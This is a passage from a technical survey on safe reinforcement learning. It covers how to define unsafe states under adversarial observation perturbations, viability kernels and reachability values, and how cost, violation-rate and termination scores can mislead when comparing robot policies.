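For this rule, ρ also measures how much the run would have to change to change the verdict. If ρ is +0.1, the car could have been up to 0.1 metres per second faster at every sample without breaking the rule. This margin is in true speed, so it is not directly comparable with the perturbation budget ε, which limits changes to the readings. Small errors in the readings can build up over many steps into a large change in speed.

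The problem of units also arises when a rule combines different quantities. Suppose a second rule requires the car to stay at least 0.5 metres from the side walls. A car that is 0.2 metres per second under its speed limit and 0.15 metres clear of the required gap gets a combined value of 0.15, the smaller of the two margins, so the wall appears to be the tighter constraint. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 10% for speed and 30% for the wall, which makes speed the tighter constraint. Positive rescaling never affects whether a run passes, but it can change which constraint the adversary attacks.

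A precise formula can still mislabel a run if its author left out a requirement. A car that repeats the pattern 2.6, 2.6, 1.9 breaks the speed limit two thirds of the time, yet it satisfies the rule with a value of +0.1. Replacing $F_{[0,2]}(v\le 2)$ with $F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,3]}(v\le 2)$ rules out this pattern by requiring the car to stay within the limit for 3 seconds once it returns. The stricter rule still allows a car to reach 20 metres per second briefly, unless the designer also adds a hard upper limit.

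How often the simulator records the car's speed can also affect whether a violation is detected. With one sample a second, a car that slowed to 1.9 between two samples and sped up again would seem never to have slowed down, and the recording would wrongly show a violation. If a rule forbids a certain speed at all times, a real violation can go undetected when the speed peaks between samples.

### Judgements learned from people

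Some unwanted behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to specify. A person can watch two short clips of a robot and say which one looks more menacing without naming a joint angle or a speed. RAT, the method behind the earlier example of a robot and a bomb, uses such preferences to define what the adversary should make the policy do.

Methods that learn from preferences usually train a scoring function $\hat r$ on pairs of clips. If $R(A)$ is the sum of the scores over all the steps in clip A, the model's predicted probability that a person chooses A over B is

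$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

If clip A totals 3 and clip B totals 1, the model predicts that people will pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's actual choices.

RAT uses preference learning to train an *intention policy* that behaves the way people marked as the target. At the same time, it trains an adversary to perturb the observations of the policy under test so that this policy behaves like the intention policy. A weighting function emphasises some states over others during training to make the attack more effective. Earlier attacks of this kind, called *behaviour-targeted* attacks, needed a target policy in advance. In simulated robot tasks, RAT induced specific behaviours more successfully than existing attacks.

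A behaviour can express more than a target state because it covers what the robot does in many situations, but it doesn't identify which individual states are unsafe. The formula above depends only on the difference between two total scores. If the clips are equally long, adding 10 to the score of every step changes none of the predicted choices, so the scores have no natural zero that could separate safe states from unsafe ones. People's choices show which of two clips is worse, but both clips may be harmless, or both dangerous. To count violations, the tester has to ask people a separate question, such as whether each clip is acceptable.

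People also judge only what they can see. In a video, the corridor car looks the same at 1.9 metres per second as at 2.1, so preferences would be a poor way to enforce its speed limit. People may also rate a clumsy but harmless movement as more dangerous than a smooth one that overloads a joint.

### Constraints recovered from demonstrations

Recordings of safe behaviour can replace human comparisons. Fan and colleagues recover a constraint from demonstrations and use it to attack a policy whose internal workings the adversary cannot inspect. Their method can be written as

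$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \hat c_\phi\Big(f_\psi\big(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The surrogate $\hat\pi$ is a model that stands in for the policy under test. Its action goes into $f_\psi$, a dynamics model that Fan and colleagues fit using only the observations, actions and next observations in the demonstrations. The learned constraint $\hat c_\phi$ then scores the predicted next observation. After adjusting the current observation several times, the adversary gives it to the real policy and starts a new search at the next step.

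The constraint doesn't take the action as input, so an action affects the score only if the dynamics model predicts that it will change the next observation. This suits dangers that show up in the robot's position or speed, but it can't directly represent a limit on the action itself.

The greater difficulty is that safe demonstrations do not show which of the unvisited states are unsafe. Suppose a tester trains a classifier to separate states that demonstrators visited from states that they did not. The training data consist of 500 demonstrated states and 500 others, and the simulator's cost function marks 100 of the others as violations. A classifier that separated the two groups perfectly would flag all 500 of the others, but only a fifth of them would be violations. The rest might be places that the demonstrators had no reason to visit, such as an empty corner of the room.

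The opposite mistake occurs when the demonstrators are not perfectly safe. A policy can pass the usual cost limit and still enter the unsafe set on some steps. If a tester uses its runs as safe demonstrations, the classifier learns to accept those violations. A tester should therefore check a learned constraint on independently labelled states and report how many violations it finds and how many of its alarms are false, because accuracy at recognising demonstrators measures neither.

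A tester can get more informative training data by including known failures. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) trained a detector on states that its own attack had generated. Unsafe runs were hard to find. For one Humanoid policy with a budget of 0.001, random perturbations succeeded 0.38% of the time and a guided search 2.00%. A detector trained this way learns from real violations, but only of the kinds that the search found. Because labelling those violations requires an existing definition of "unsafe", the detector can predict violations of that definition but can't replace it.

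### The same car under different definitions

The table compares how the three methods label the same behaviour. The target is the corridor car's lowest-reward state, which is standing still. The formula is the original 2-second rule, and the classifier was trained only on demonstrations of ordinary driving.

| What the car does | Lowest-reward target | 2-second rule | Demonstration classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
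| Stops in an empty corridor | Failure | Satisfied | Flagged if no demonstrator stopped |
| Drives at 3 m/s for 10 seconds | Far from failure | Broken | Flagged if no demonstrator drove that fast |
| Drives at 2.3 m/s for one second | Far from failure | Satisfied | Accepted if demonstrators also did it |
| Hits a box at 1.5 m/s | Closer to failure than normal driving | Satisfied | Depends on whether the observations show the contact |

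None of them reliably catches the collision. The target and the formula miss it because they concern only speed, and a designer who had thought of boxes could correct either with a one-line change. Correcting the classifier would require new observations or data. A person comparing videos would probably notice the collision immediately, even if nobody had thought of boxes beforehand, which is the main argument for using human judgement.

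The methods also differ in what they require. To set a target by hand, someone has to know which number in the state is the height and which is the speed. A formula requires an engineer who can state the rule exactly and a simulator that records the true values of the quantities in the rule. Collecting preferences takes people's time, and demonstrations require an operator whose behaviour is safe enough to copy.

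When someone can write a formula, it is the best choice for counting violations, because another laboratory can apply it to the same recording and get the same answer. Targets and learned constraints are better suited to guiding the adversary, where a mistake mostly makes the attack weaker. In simulation, Fan and colleagues use their learned constraint to select the perturbations and the benchmark's own cost function to count the violations. If the learned constraint wrongly marks an empty corner as dangerous, the adversary wastes effort driving the robot there, but the reported cost does not rise.

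## States from which a violation can no longer be avoided

The definitions so far classify a state or a run by what has already happened, but a violation can become unavoidable before it occurs. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second, its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second, and the only violation is touching the wall. Stopping from speed $v$ with braking $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, so this car needs 4 metres. If the wall is 3 metres away, the car has not yet committed a violation, but it will hit the wall even at full braking.

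| Time (s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Gap to wall (m) | 3.00 | 2.06 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Distance needed to stop (m) | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Cost so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The car hits the wall at 2 metres per second after 1 second, or 20 steps in a simulator running at 20 steps a second. In every column, the car is 1 metre short of the distance it needs to stop. Full braking can't reduce that shortfall, and gentler braking increases it.

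### Lost states and the viability kernel

Call a state *lost* if no allowed sequence of actions keeps the system out of the unsafe set. When the physics involves no chance, the lost states are

$$\mathcal{L}=\{s_0 : \text{for every sequence } a_0,a_1,\dots \text{ there is a } t\ge 0 \text{ with } s_t\in\mathcal{S}_c\}$$

The states outside $\mathcal{L}$ form the *viability kernel*, which *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes as the states from which a controller can avoid failure at all times. Some controller could stay safe from any state in the kernel, but the policy under test may still crash.

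The idea appeared in robotics before it appeared in safe reinforcement learning. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a motion planning textbook, notes that the region is just the obstacle when the robot is at rest and grows with the square of the speed. At 8 metres per second, the car above would need 16 metres to stop. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call states "irrecoverable" if they are not yet violations but lead to one whatever the policy does.

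Whether a violation can still be avoided from a given state depends on what the machine can do. A robot that can steer may be able to swerve around a small obstacle even when it is too late to stop. By contrast, LaValle describes a small aircraft that flies into a network of caves and may be bound to crash long before it touches rock. If so, any aircraft that can no longer avoid entering the caves is also bound to crash. For road vehicles, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* that a swerve that clears the obstacle can send the car into a skid. They therefore combine distance to the obstacle and chassis stability in one safety margin.

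*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) points out that the kernel shrinks if the controller must also cope with the worst disturbance that might occur. If a wet patch could cut the car's braking to 1.6 metres per second every second, the car would need 5 metres to stop. From 4.5 metres away, it could stop before the wall on a dry floor but not in the worst case, so a tester has to state which disturbances the definition allows.

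### The worst margin along a run

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, turns this definition into a number. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when the state violates the limit. For the car, $g$ is the gap to the wall, and it becomes negative if the car would have travelled past the wall. The safety value of a policy is the smallest margin it will have from now on:

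$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\min_{k\ge 0}\, g(s_{t+k})$$

That smallest margin occurs either now or later, so the value at one step follows from the value at the next. Choosing the best action at every step gives the value for the best possible controller:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\min\{g(s_t),\,V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})\} \qquad V^{*}(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V^{*}(s')\Big\}$$

With an adversary that can push the car, $\max_a V^*(s')$ becomes $\max_a\min_d V^*(s')$, where $d$ is the push. A state is lost when $V^*$ is negative. For the car, the best controller brakes fully, so $V^*$ is the gap minus the stopping distance. That is −1 metre in every column of the table, including the four where the cost is still zero. (A car that comes to rest exactly at the wall has a value of zero, and counts as safe here.)

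Expected cost follows a similar recursion, $J^\pi(s_t)=c_t+\gamma J^\pi(s_{t+1})$, but it sums over time, whereas the safety value takes a minimum. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mismatch as the main obstacle to using ordinary reinforcement learning for reachability. If one robot strays 0.1 metres over a boundary for one step and another stays 0.1 metres over it for 200 steps, their binary costs are 1 and 200, but their safety values are both −0.1. Only the first robot would meet the usual cost limit of 25, but both fail on the safety value because it measures how far a policy strays, not for how long.

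### When only this policy is beyond recovery

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes the states from which a given policy stays safe from the larger set from which at least one policy would. Suppose the policy under test never brakes at more than half strength, which reduces its speed by 1 metre per second every second. From 4 metres per second, it needs 8 metres to stop. If the wall is 6 metres away, this policy will hit it at 2 metres per second after 2 seconds, although a controller that braked at full strength would stop with 2 metres to spare. If the wall is only 3 metres away, no controller could stop in time.

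These claims need different evidence. To find out whether this policy will recover, a tester can restore the state in the simulator and let the policy continue with accurate observations. If the simulator or policy involves chance, the tester repeats the run and reports how often the policy recovers. One successful sequence of actions is enough to show that some controller could have recovered, as long as it ends somewhere plainly safe, such as at a standstill. Showing that no controller could have recovered means ruling out every sequence, and with nine braking levels and 20 steps there are about $10^{19}$. The wall example avoids this search only because full braking is obviously the best response.

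### A joint value for reward and safety

The training method in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of states. The kernel Ω contains the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, whatever disturbances an adversary chooses within its limits. Its subset $\Omega^\pi$ contains the states from which the current policy does so. The adversary sees each action before choosing its disturbance.

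They illustrate Ω with a point that has to stay between −1 and 1 on a line and can accelerate by at most 1 in either direction. In continuous time and without disturbances, the kernel is

$$\Omega=\Big\{(x,v): |x|\le 1,\ \ \Big|x+\tfrac{v|v|}{2}\Big|\le 1\Big\}$$

The second condition is the stopping-distance rule again. At the centre, with a speed of 1.5, the point can't stop before 1.125, so it can no longer avoid a violation.

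Rao and colleagues then learn one value for reward and safety together. A *Bellman operator* is the rule that updates the value of a state from the value of the next one, and theirs gives each action the value

$$Q=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,g\}+\gamma\min\big\{\,r+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\ Q^{\text{safe}}_{\pi}\big\}$$

$Q^{\text{safe}}_{\pi}$ is the safety value of the policy being learned, and it caps the future reward. If an action leads to a state from which the policy will fail, this cap is negative, so the second minimum is also negative, however large the expected reward. Multiplying $g$ by a large constant keeps the cap from affecting safe actions. Rao and colleagues prove that a finite-state version converges to the best return a safe policy can achieve, under conditions that include a large enough constant.

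Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, on three walking and balancing tasks from Gymnasium (a standard collection of control tasks) and eight speed-limited tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. A learned adversary pushed the torso to topple the body or drive it over the speed limit. Each violating step added 1 to the cost, and the cost limit was zero. They trained every method five times per task and ran each policy for 300 episodes. They also trained the comparison methods against an adversary. One was a *safety filter*, which leaves a reward-seeking policy alone until its next action appears unsafe and then takes over. Another was PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training. The table gives average return, then average cost, for four of the tasks.

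| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 |
| Walker2d, speed limit (v0) | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 |

JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03 on any task. On the Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, a cost of 0.03 would mean about 45 falls in 1,500 episodes. That is a small number but more than the theory allows, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee. The safety filter's cost was as low or lower on seven of the eleven tasks, so JointSAC's clearest advantage over the filter is its return, which was higher on ten. PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 152.87 has a standard deviation of 341, which is about what we would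 expect if one training run in five had failed.

Rao and colleagues chose a challenging push force for each body, and report that anything stronger caused many violations for every method. The near-zero costs therefore come from pushes just below the strength at which the policies start to fail. The pushes changed the physics but left the observations accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how JointSAC would behave if someone altered its sensor readings.

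### Dating the induction

Suppose the earlier car with full brakes has a policy that drives at 4 metres per second until it measures a gap of 5 metres or less, then brakes fully. In a clean run, the car stops 1 metre from the wall. The tester now adds 2 metres to the measured gap for ten steps.

| Step | True gap (m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | The perturbation starts, so the policy does not brake |
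| 5 | 4.0 | Full braking could still just stop the car |
| 6 | 3.8 | The car is lost |
| 10 | 3.0 | The perturbation ends and the policy brakes fully |
| 30 | 0 | The car hits the wall at 2 m/s and incurs its first cost |

The simulator's cost records the violation at step 30. Under the wider definition, the perturbation had made the violation unavoidable by step 6, more than a second earlier. The next four steps made the crash worse, since a car that began full braking at step 6 would have hit the wall at 0.9 metres per second.

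All the observations in the 20 steps before the crash are accurate. A tester who counted violations only while the perturbation was active would find none and wrongly conclude that the perturbation was harmless. Stopping the recording at step 25 would lead to the same mistake. The episode has to continue after the perturbation ends for at least as long as a lost state can take to become a violation. The tester still needs matched clean runs to show that the perturbation caused the violation, and the comparison should include these later steps.

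The time at which a violation becomes unavoidable also depends on which definition the tester uses. With the half-strength brakes described earlier, the policy could no longer avoid a violation once the gap fell below 8 metres, but a better controller could have avoided one until the gap fell to 4 metres. A tester should report when the policy could no longer recover and, where it can be established, when no controller could have prevented the violation.

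### Why the boundary is hard to find

For a small system, a computer can find the kernel by working backwards. It starts with every state that meets the limit, removes each state from which every action leads outside the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. Rao and colleagues did this exactly for the moving point, using a grid of 60,379 states and nine actions.

The grid becomes unmanageable as the number of measured quantities grows. With 100 grid points per quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and ten need $10^{20}$. A simulated walker has more than ten quantities. In his textbook, LaValle considered the region of inevitable collision too complicated to compute in sampling-based planning. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations of inevitable-collision states were either too conservative or unable to guarantee safety.

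One shortcut is to look only a limited number of steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) stops the backward calculation after a finite number of rounds. This can count an unsafe state as safe if its violation lies beyond the last round, but never the reverse. A ten-step calculation would count the car 3 metres from the wall as safe, because its violation is 20 steps away. Thomas and colleagues assumed that unavoidable violations occur within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$, and planned ten steps ahead for four simulated bodies that could fall or flip over. Ten worked slightly better than five, but they did not know the true $H^*$, so this doesn't establish that ten was enough.

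Researchers can also train a network to estimate the safety value. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on recordings of real cars driven at their limits, because grid methods could not handle realistic vehicle dynamics. Learning usually requires a discount factor so that the repeated updates settle on one answer. A common version, which Rao and colleagues also use, is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\{g(s),\,V(s')\}$$

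This mixes the present margin into the future one and can hide a crash. At step 6, the wall is 3.8 metres away and the car's true safety value is −0.2. With γ at 0.99 and full braking, the formula gives about +0.3, which marks the car as safe even though it can no longer avoid the wall. With γ at 0.999, it gives about −0.15, which has the correct sign. El-Hajj and colleagues instead multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. This keeps negative margins negative, so the car's value is about −0.13. Their result applies to the exact solution, and a network trained to approximate it can still make errors.

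A high return is poor evidence that a network has learned where violations become unavoidable. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on the pole-balancing task CartPole, with a reward of 1 for every safe step. With γ at 0.99, a state that can stay safe forever has a value of 100, and one that must fail after 20 steps has a value of about 18. The paper labelled a state safe if its estimated value was at least 50, then checked the labels on a sample of states. A state failed the check if it was labelled safe but was already a violation, or had no action that kept the cart and pole sufficiently far inside the safe region. Two network designs earned average returns of 493 and 500, but only 48% and 75% of the sampled states passed.

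A tester who uses a learned boundary should check it by restoring states on both sides and running the simulator forward. If any controller avoids a violation from a state labelled lost, the label is wrong. Without a reliable boundary, the tester can still establish that the violation became unavoidable after the last state from which a search found a way to avoid it, and no later than the first violation.

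## Turning visits to unsafe states into a score

A test gives the tester a cost for every step of every episode. To compare two policies, or one policy with and without a perturbation, the tester has to reduce this record to a few numbers. Suppose there are $N$ episodes, each planned to last $H$ steps. Episode $i$ actually lasts $T_i$ steps, has a total cost of $C_i$, and includes $V_i$ steps with a cost above zero. These are the usual scores:

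| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | How much cost does an average episode incur? |
| Violation rate | $\sum_i V_i \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ | What share of the executed steps were violations? |
| Share of episodes with any violation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[V_i>0]$ | How likely is an episode to include a violation? |
| Time to first violation | $\min\{t : c_{i,t}>0\}$ | How soon does the policy first break a limit? |
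| Depth of violation | $\max_t \max(0,\,-g(s_{i,t}))$ | How far past the limit does it go at worst? |
| Termination rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[T_i<H]$ | How often does an episode end early? |
| Expected cost against a limit | $J_c(\pi)\le d$ | Does the policy stay within its allowance? |

Fan and colleagues calculate the violation rate as total cost divided by total steps. This works because all their costs are 0 or 1, so $C_i$ equals $V_i$. With a graded cost, the same division would give the average cost per step, not the share of steps with a violation.

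An episode without a violation has no time to first violation, and leaving such episodes out of the average makes a policy look less safe than it is. If one episode in ten has a violation at step 5 and the other nine have none, the average is 5, even though the policy is mostly safe. The share of episodes still free of violations at a given step is a better measure.

Depth uses the safety margin $g$ from the previous section, so it has the same unit as the limit and does not measure how long a violation lasts.

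The termination rate depends on the simulator's rules as well as on the policy. CRAX, by Tomilin and colleagues, never ends an episode early for the HalfCheetah or the two-part arm, so their termination rate is zero however badly the policy behaves. In other tasks, an episode may end early because the robot has succeeded, and the tester should not count those endings.

### How a crash can lower the cost

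Suppose two hypothetical policies run on a task with a 300-step horizon and a cost of 1 for each step that violates a safety limit. Policy A completes the episode and violates the limit on 30 steps. Policy B violates it on 24 of the first 60 steps and then crashes, which ends the episode.

| | Steps executed | Episode cost | Violation rate | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | No |
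| Policy B | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | Yes |

B has the lower cost, although it breaks the limit four times as often and then crashes. Under the usual cost limit of 25, B would pass and A would fail. This happens because, as Fan and colleagues point out, episode cost equals the violation rate multiplied by the number of steps executed. A crash ends the episode, so the policy incurs no further cost.

The rate also depends on how the tester averages it. Suppose one policy produced both of these episodes. Dividing all its violations by all its steps gives 54/360, or 0.15, while averaging the two episode rates gives 0.25. Fan and colleagues use the first method, which gives long episodes more weight, so early crashes affect the result less.

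The same effect appeared in their experiments with DroneCircle, the drone version of Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle task. As the perturbation budget ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The mean episode cost rose from 27.2 at a budget of 0.01 to 54.8 at 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at 0.10. A tester who looked only at episode cost would conclude that this last doubling of the budget had weakened the attack.

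At a budget of 0.01, dividing the episode cost by the cost per step gives about 295 steps, so the drone usually flew nearly the whole episode. If it had flown all 300 steps at the cost per step recorded for the largest budget, the episode cost would have been about 79. This is a rough estimate, because the steps before a crash may be worse than those that would have followed. Fan and colleagues explain the fall in cost in their text, but their main chart stops at a budget of 0.05 and shows only the range where cost rises.

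The violation rate can be misleading too, because a policy that crashes on its first step without breaking any other limit has a rate of zero if crashing is assigned no cost. Fan and colleagues therefore report episode cost, violation rate and termination rate together whenever episode lengths change.

### Counting the steps a robot never drove

The same study used a different score for the wheeled robot on the indoor track. The robot drove segments of up to 300 steps. Its policy received the robot's speed, its turning rate and 128 numbers that a neural network extracted from the camera image. The adversary could change each of these 130 inputs by at most 0.1. This represents someone who has compromised the software between the camera and the policy. The experiment did not test attacks on the camera itself.

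An operator marked the moment when the robot left the track, which ended the segment. With the undriven steps counted as violations, Fan and colleagues score each segment as

$$\text{corrected cost}_i=\frac{V_i+(H-T_i)}{H}$$

| Perturbation | Segments that left the track | Mean corrected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random, same budget | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Attack built from demonstrations | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |

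Under attack, the median segment lasted 93 steps. A segment that ends at step 93 has a corrected cost of at least 69%, even if the robot obeyed every limit until then, so undriven steps account for most of the 65.2%. In a stronger version of the attack, the adversary had access to the policy's network and twice the budget. The robot left the track in all nine segments, which had a median length of 35 steps and a mean corrected cost of 88.4%. Leaving at step 35 without any earlier violation would give 88.3%. At that strength, the score mostly measures how early the robot left the track and is nearly useless for measuring how often it was speeding.

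The correction reverses the order of the two invented policies. A has a corrected cost of 30/300, or 0.10. B has 24 violations and 240 undriven steps, which gives 264/300, or 0.88.

The correction is a judgement about how bad a crash is, and it gives late crashes a very low cost. A policy that obeys every limit and crashes at step 290 has a corrected cost of 10/300, or 0.03, which is lower than A's. Another option is to add a fixed cost for the crash, as Tomilin and colleagues do for falls in CRAX's Pathway task. Any fixed cost above 6 would make B worse than A, and a late crash would add as much as an early one. But a policy that crashed at step 10 after four violations would still have a lower total than B. Neither correction replaces the termination rate, so a tester should report that rate as well.

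### Equal averages and unequal risks

Averaging over episodes also hides how violations are distributed among them. Suppose every episode runs for 300 steps, and each violating step adds 1 to the episode's cost. A steady policy with a cost of 24 in every episode has the same average as an erratic policy with a cost of 240 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others.

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
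|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 24 | 24 |
| Violation rate | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 100% | 10% |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 24 | 240 |

Both policies meet a limit of 25. Which one is more dangerous depends on what a violation does. If a single contact could kill somebody, the steady policy is worse because it creates that danger in every episode. If each violation instead overloads a motor that burns out after 100 such steps in one episode, the erratic policy is worse because it destroys the motor in a tenth of its episodes, while the steady one never does.

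Published results also show that the two kinds of score can disagree. Wagner and colleagues report *safety probability*, the share of episodes without any violation, alongside mean cost. These are their figures for three methods that adjust a penalty on cost during training, on a task where a simulated car drives around a circle:

| Method | Mean episode cost | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18 | 0.81 |
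| PPO-Lagrangian | 22 | 0.86 |
| CPPO-PID | 27 | 0.91 |

TRPO-Lagrangian looks safest by mean cost and least safe by safety probability. Dividing mean cost by the share of episodes with violations gives roughly 95 per violating episode for TRPO-Lagrangian and 300 for CPPO-PID, so fewer CPPO-PID episodes had violations, but those violations were much longer or more numerous. Results varied widely among the five training runs for each method, with standard deviations of 33 to 55 on cost. They show that the two measures can disagree, but they don't establish which method is safer.

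A tester can keep more of this information by reporting the whole distribution of cost. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a *violation-depth profile* for this purpose. "Depth" here means the cost accumulated so far, not the distance past a limit. If $G_t$ is the total cost up to and including step $t$, the profile is

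$$\Omega_\pi(b)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[G_t\ge b]\right], \qquad J_c(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\int_0^\infty \Omega_\pi(b)\,db$$

For each amount $b$, the profile adds up the discounted steps on which the running total has reached $b$. The second formula shows that expected discounted cost is $1-\gamma$ times the area under this curve.

The invented policies illustrate this if we ignore discounting and consider only the total cost at the end of each episode. For the steady policy, the share of episodes with a total of at least $b$ is 100% up to $b = 24$ and zero above that. For the erratic policy, it is 10% up to $b = 240$ and zero above that. The area under each curve is 24. The mean depends only on this area, while the curve's shape shows whether the cost is spread evenly across episodes or concentrated in a few bad ones.

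### What a limit of 25 allows

A cost limit turns the mean into a verdict. Tomilin and colleagues apply their safety limit of 25 to every CRAX task, although the episodes differ in length by a factor of ten. If each violating step costs 1, the limit allows very different violation rates:

| Tasks | Steps per episode | Violation rate at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 12.5% |
| Lift | 500 | 5% |
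| Goal, Circle, Height | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Push, Pathway, Velocity | 2,000 | 1.25% |

The verdict can also depend on a tiny difference in cost. On the easiest level of the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian counted as safe with a mean cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS earned more reward but counted as unsafe with a mean cost of 25.1. Tomilin and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in average scores on this task at about 5% with ten training runs, which would be more than 1 unit of cost. The gap of 0.2 is therefore no evidence that either method is safer. Results this close to the limit are common because many methods relax their penalty whenever the cost falls below it. A tester should report the mean cost and its uncertainty along with the verdict.

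A limit also makes it possible to score the training process. If $\hat C(t)$ is the mean episode cost measured after $t$ training steps, Tomilin and colleagues define the cumulative violation between times $T_0$ and $T_1$ as

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

A value of 1 means that the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 25 throughout training. On the Humanoid's speed task, a method called P3O had a value above 1 but finished with a safe mean cost of 19.3. The value matters to anyone who trains a robot in the real world, but it does not measure the safety of a trained policy, which is what a perturbation test measures.

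### Average limits and zero tolerance

An average limit makes sense when costs add up and a low-cost episode can offset a high-cost one. Milosevic and colleagues give fuel and total exposure as examples. If the cost is battery charge, an operator who pays for electricity has little reason to prefer the steady policy to the erratic one. Tomilin and colleagues add that perfect safety is sometimes impossible, for instance when a self-driving car with limited sensors meets unpredictable pedestrians. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

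For violations that count as catastrophes, Wagner and colleagues write their stricter requirement as a probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\text{there is a } t \text{ with } c(s_t)>0\big]=0$$

Because costs are never negative, existing learning methods can aim for this with a cost limit of zero. Wagner and colleagues trained their comparison methods with a limit of zero and again with 15. On the easier tasks, the higher limit made the policies much less safe and barely improved their reward. On the harder tasks, it raised reward modestly and clearly reduced safety. This is good evidence that allowing some cost can reduce safety for little extra reward, but it doesn't show that zero is the right limit for a cost such as battery use.

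Setting the cost limit to zero doesn't eliminate violations. A Lagrangian method raises its penalty when cost is above the limit and lowers it when cost is below. Cost can't be negative, so with a limit of zero the penalty never falls, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to avoid this problem. Each update has to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves room to improve reward. On the hardest version of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with a point-shaped robot, SB-TRPO still had a mean cost of 18 and a safety probability of 0.68. That result would count as safe under a limit of 25, although nearly a third of the episodes included a violation. The method with the highest safety probability on that task reached only 0.88, and its average return was negative. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards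 when deploying a policy trained with their method.

They also propose a combined score, *safe reward*, which is the average return after setting the return of every violating episode to zero. For SB-TRPO on the same task, this lowers the average from 2.4 to 1.6. Safe reward is useful only for policies that earn positive returns, because replacing a negative return with zero raises the average. In a task where the point robot pushes a box, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's average rises from −0.47 to −0.29.

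Milosevic and colleagues take a third approach, which treats each violation as a chance that the run ends. The run survives a step with cost $c$ with probability $e^{-\lambda c}$, where λ sets how severe a unit of cost is. This changes only the score, and the simulator keeps running. The probability of surviving an episode with total cost $G$ is $e^{-\lambda G}$. With λ at 0.1, the steady policy survives about 9% of the time and the erratic policy 90%, although their mean costs are the same.

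A survival score suits dangers where the first disaster is final, since further violations make no difference. It is a poor substitute for a cost budget because it ignores how much cost a failed episode accumulates. If the erratic policy's bad episode cost 24,000 instead of 240, its survival score would still be 0.90, but its mean cost would rise from 24 to 2,400. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, survival can stay fixed while expected cost grows without bound.

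They also identify a case where the two scores agree. If the violation-depth profile has the form

$$\Omega_\pi(b)=\frac{e^{-b/m}}{1-\gamma}$$

then the expected discounted cost is $m$ and the survival score, averaged over a random stopping time that matches the discounting, is $1/(1+\lambda m)$. Keeping expected cost at or below $d$ is then the same as keeping survival at or above $1/(1+\lambda d)$. With $d$ at 25 and λ at 0.1, the required survival is about 0.29.

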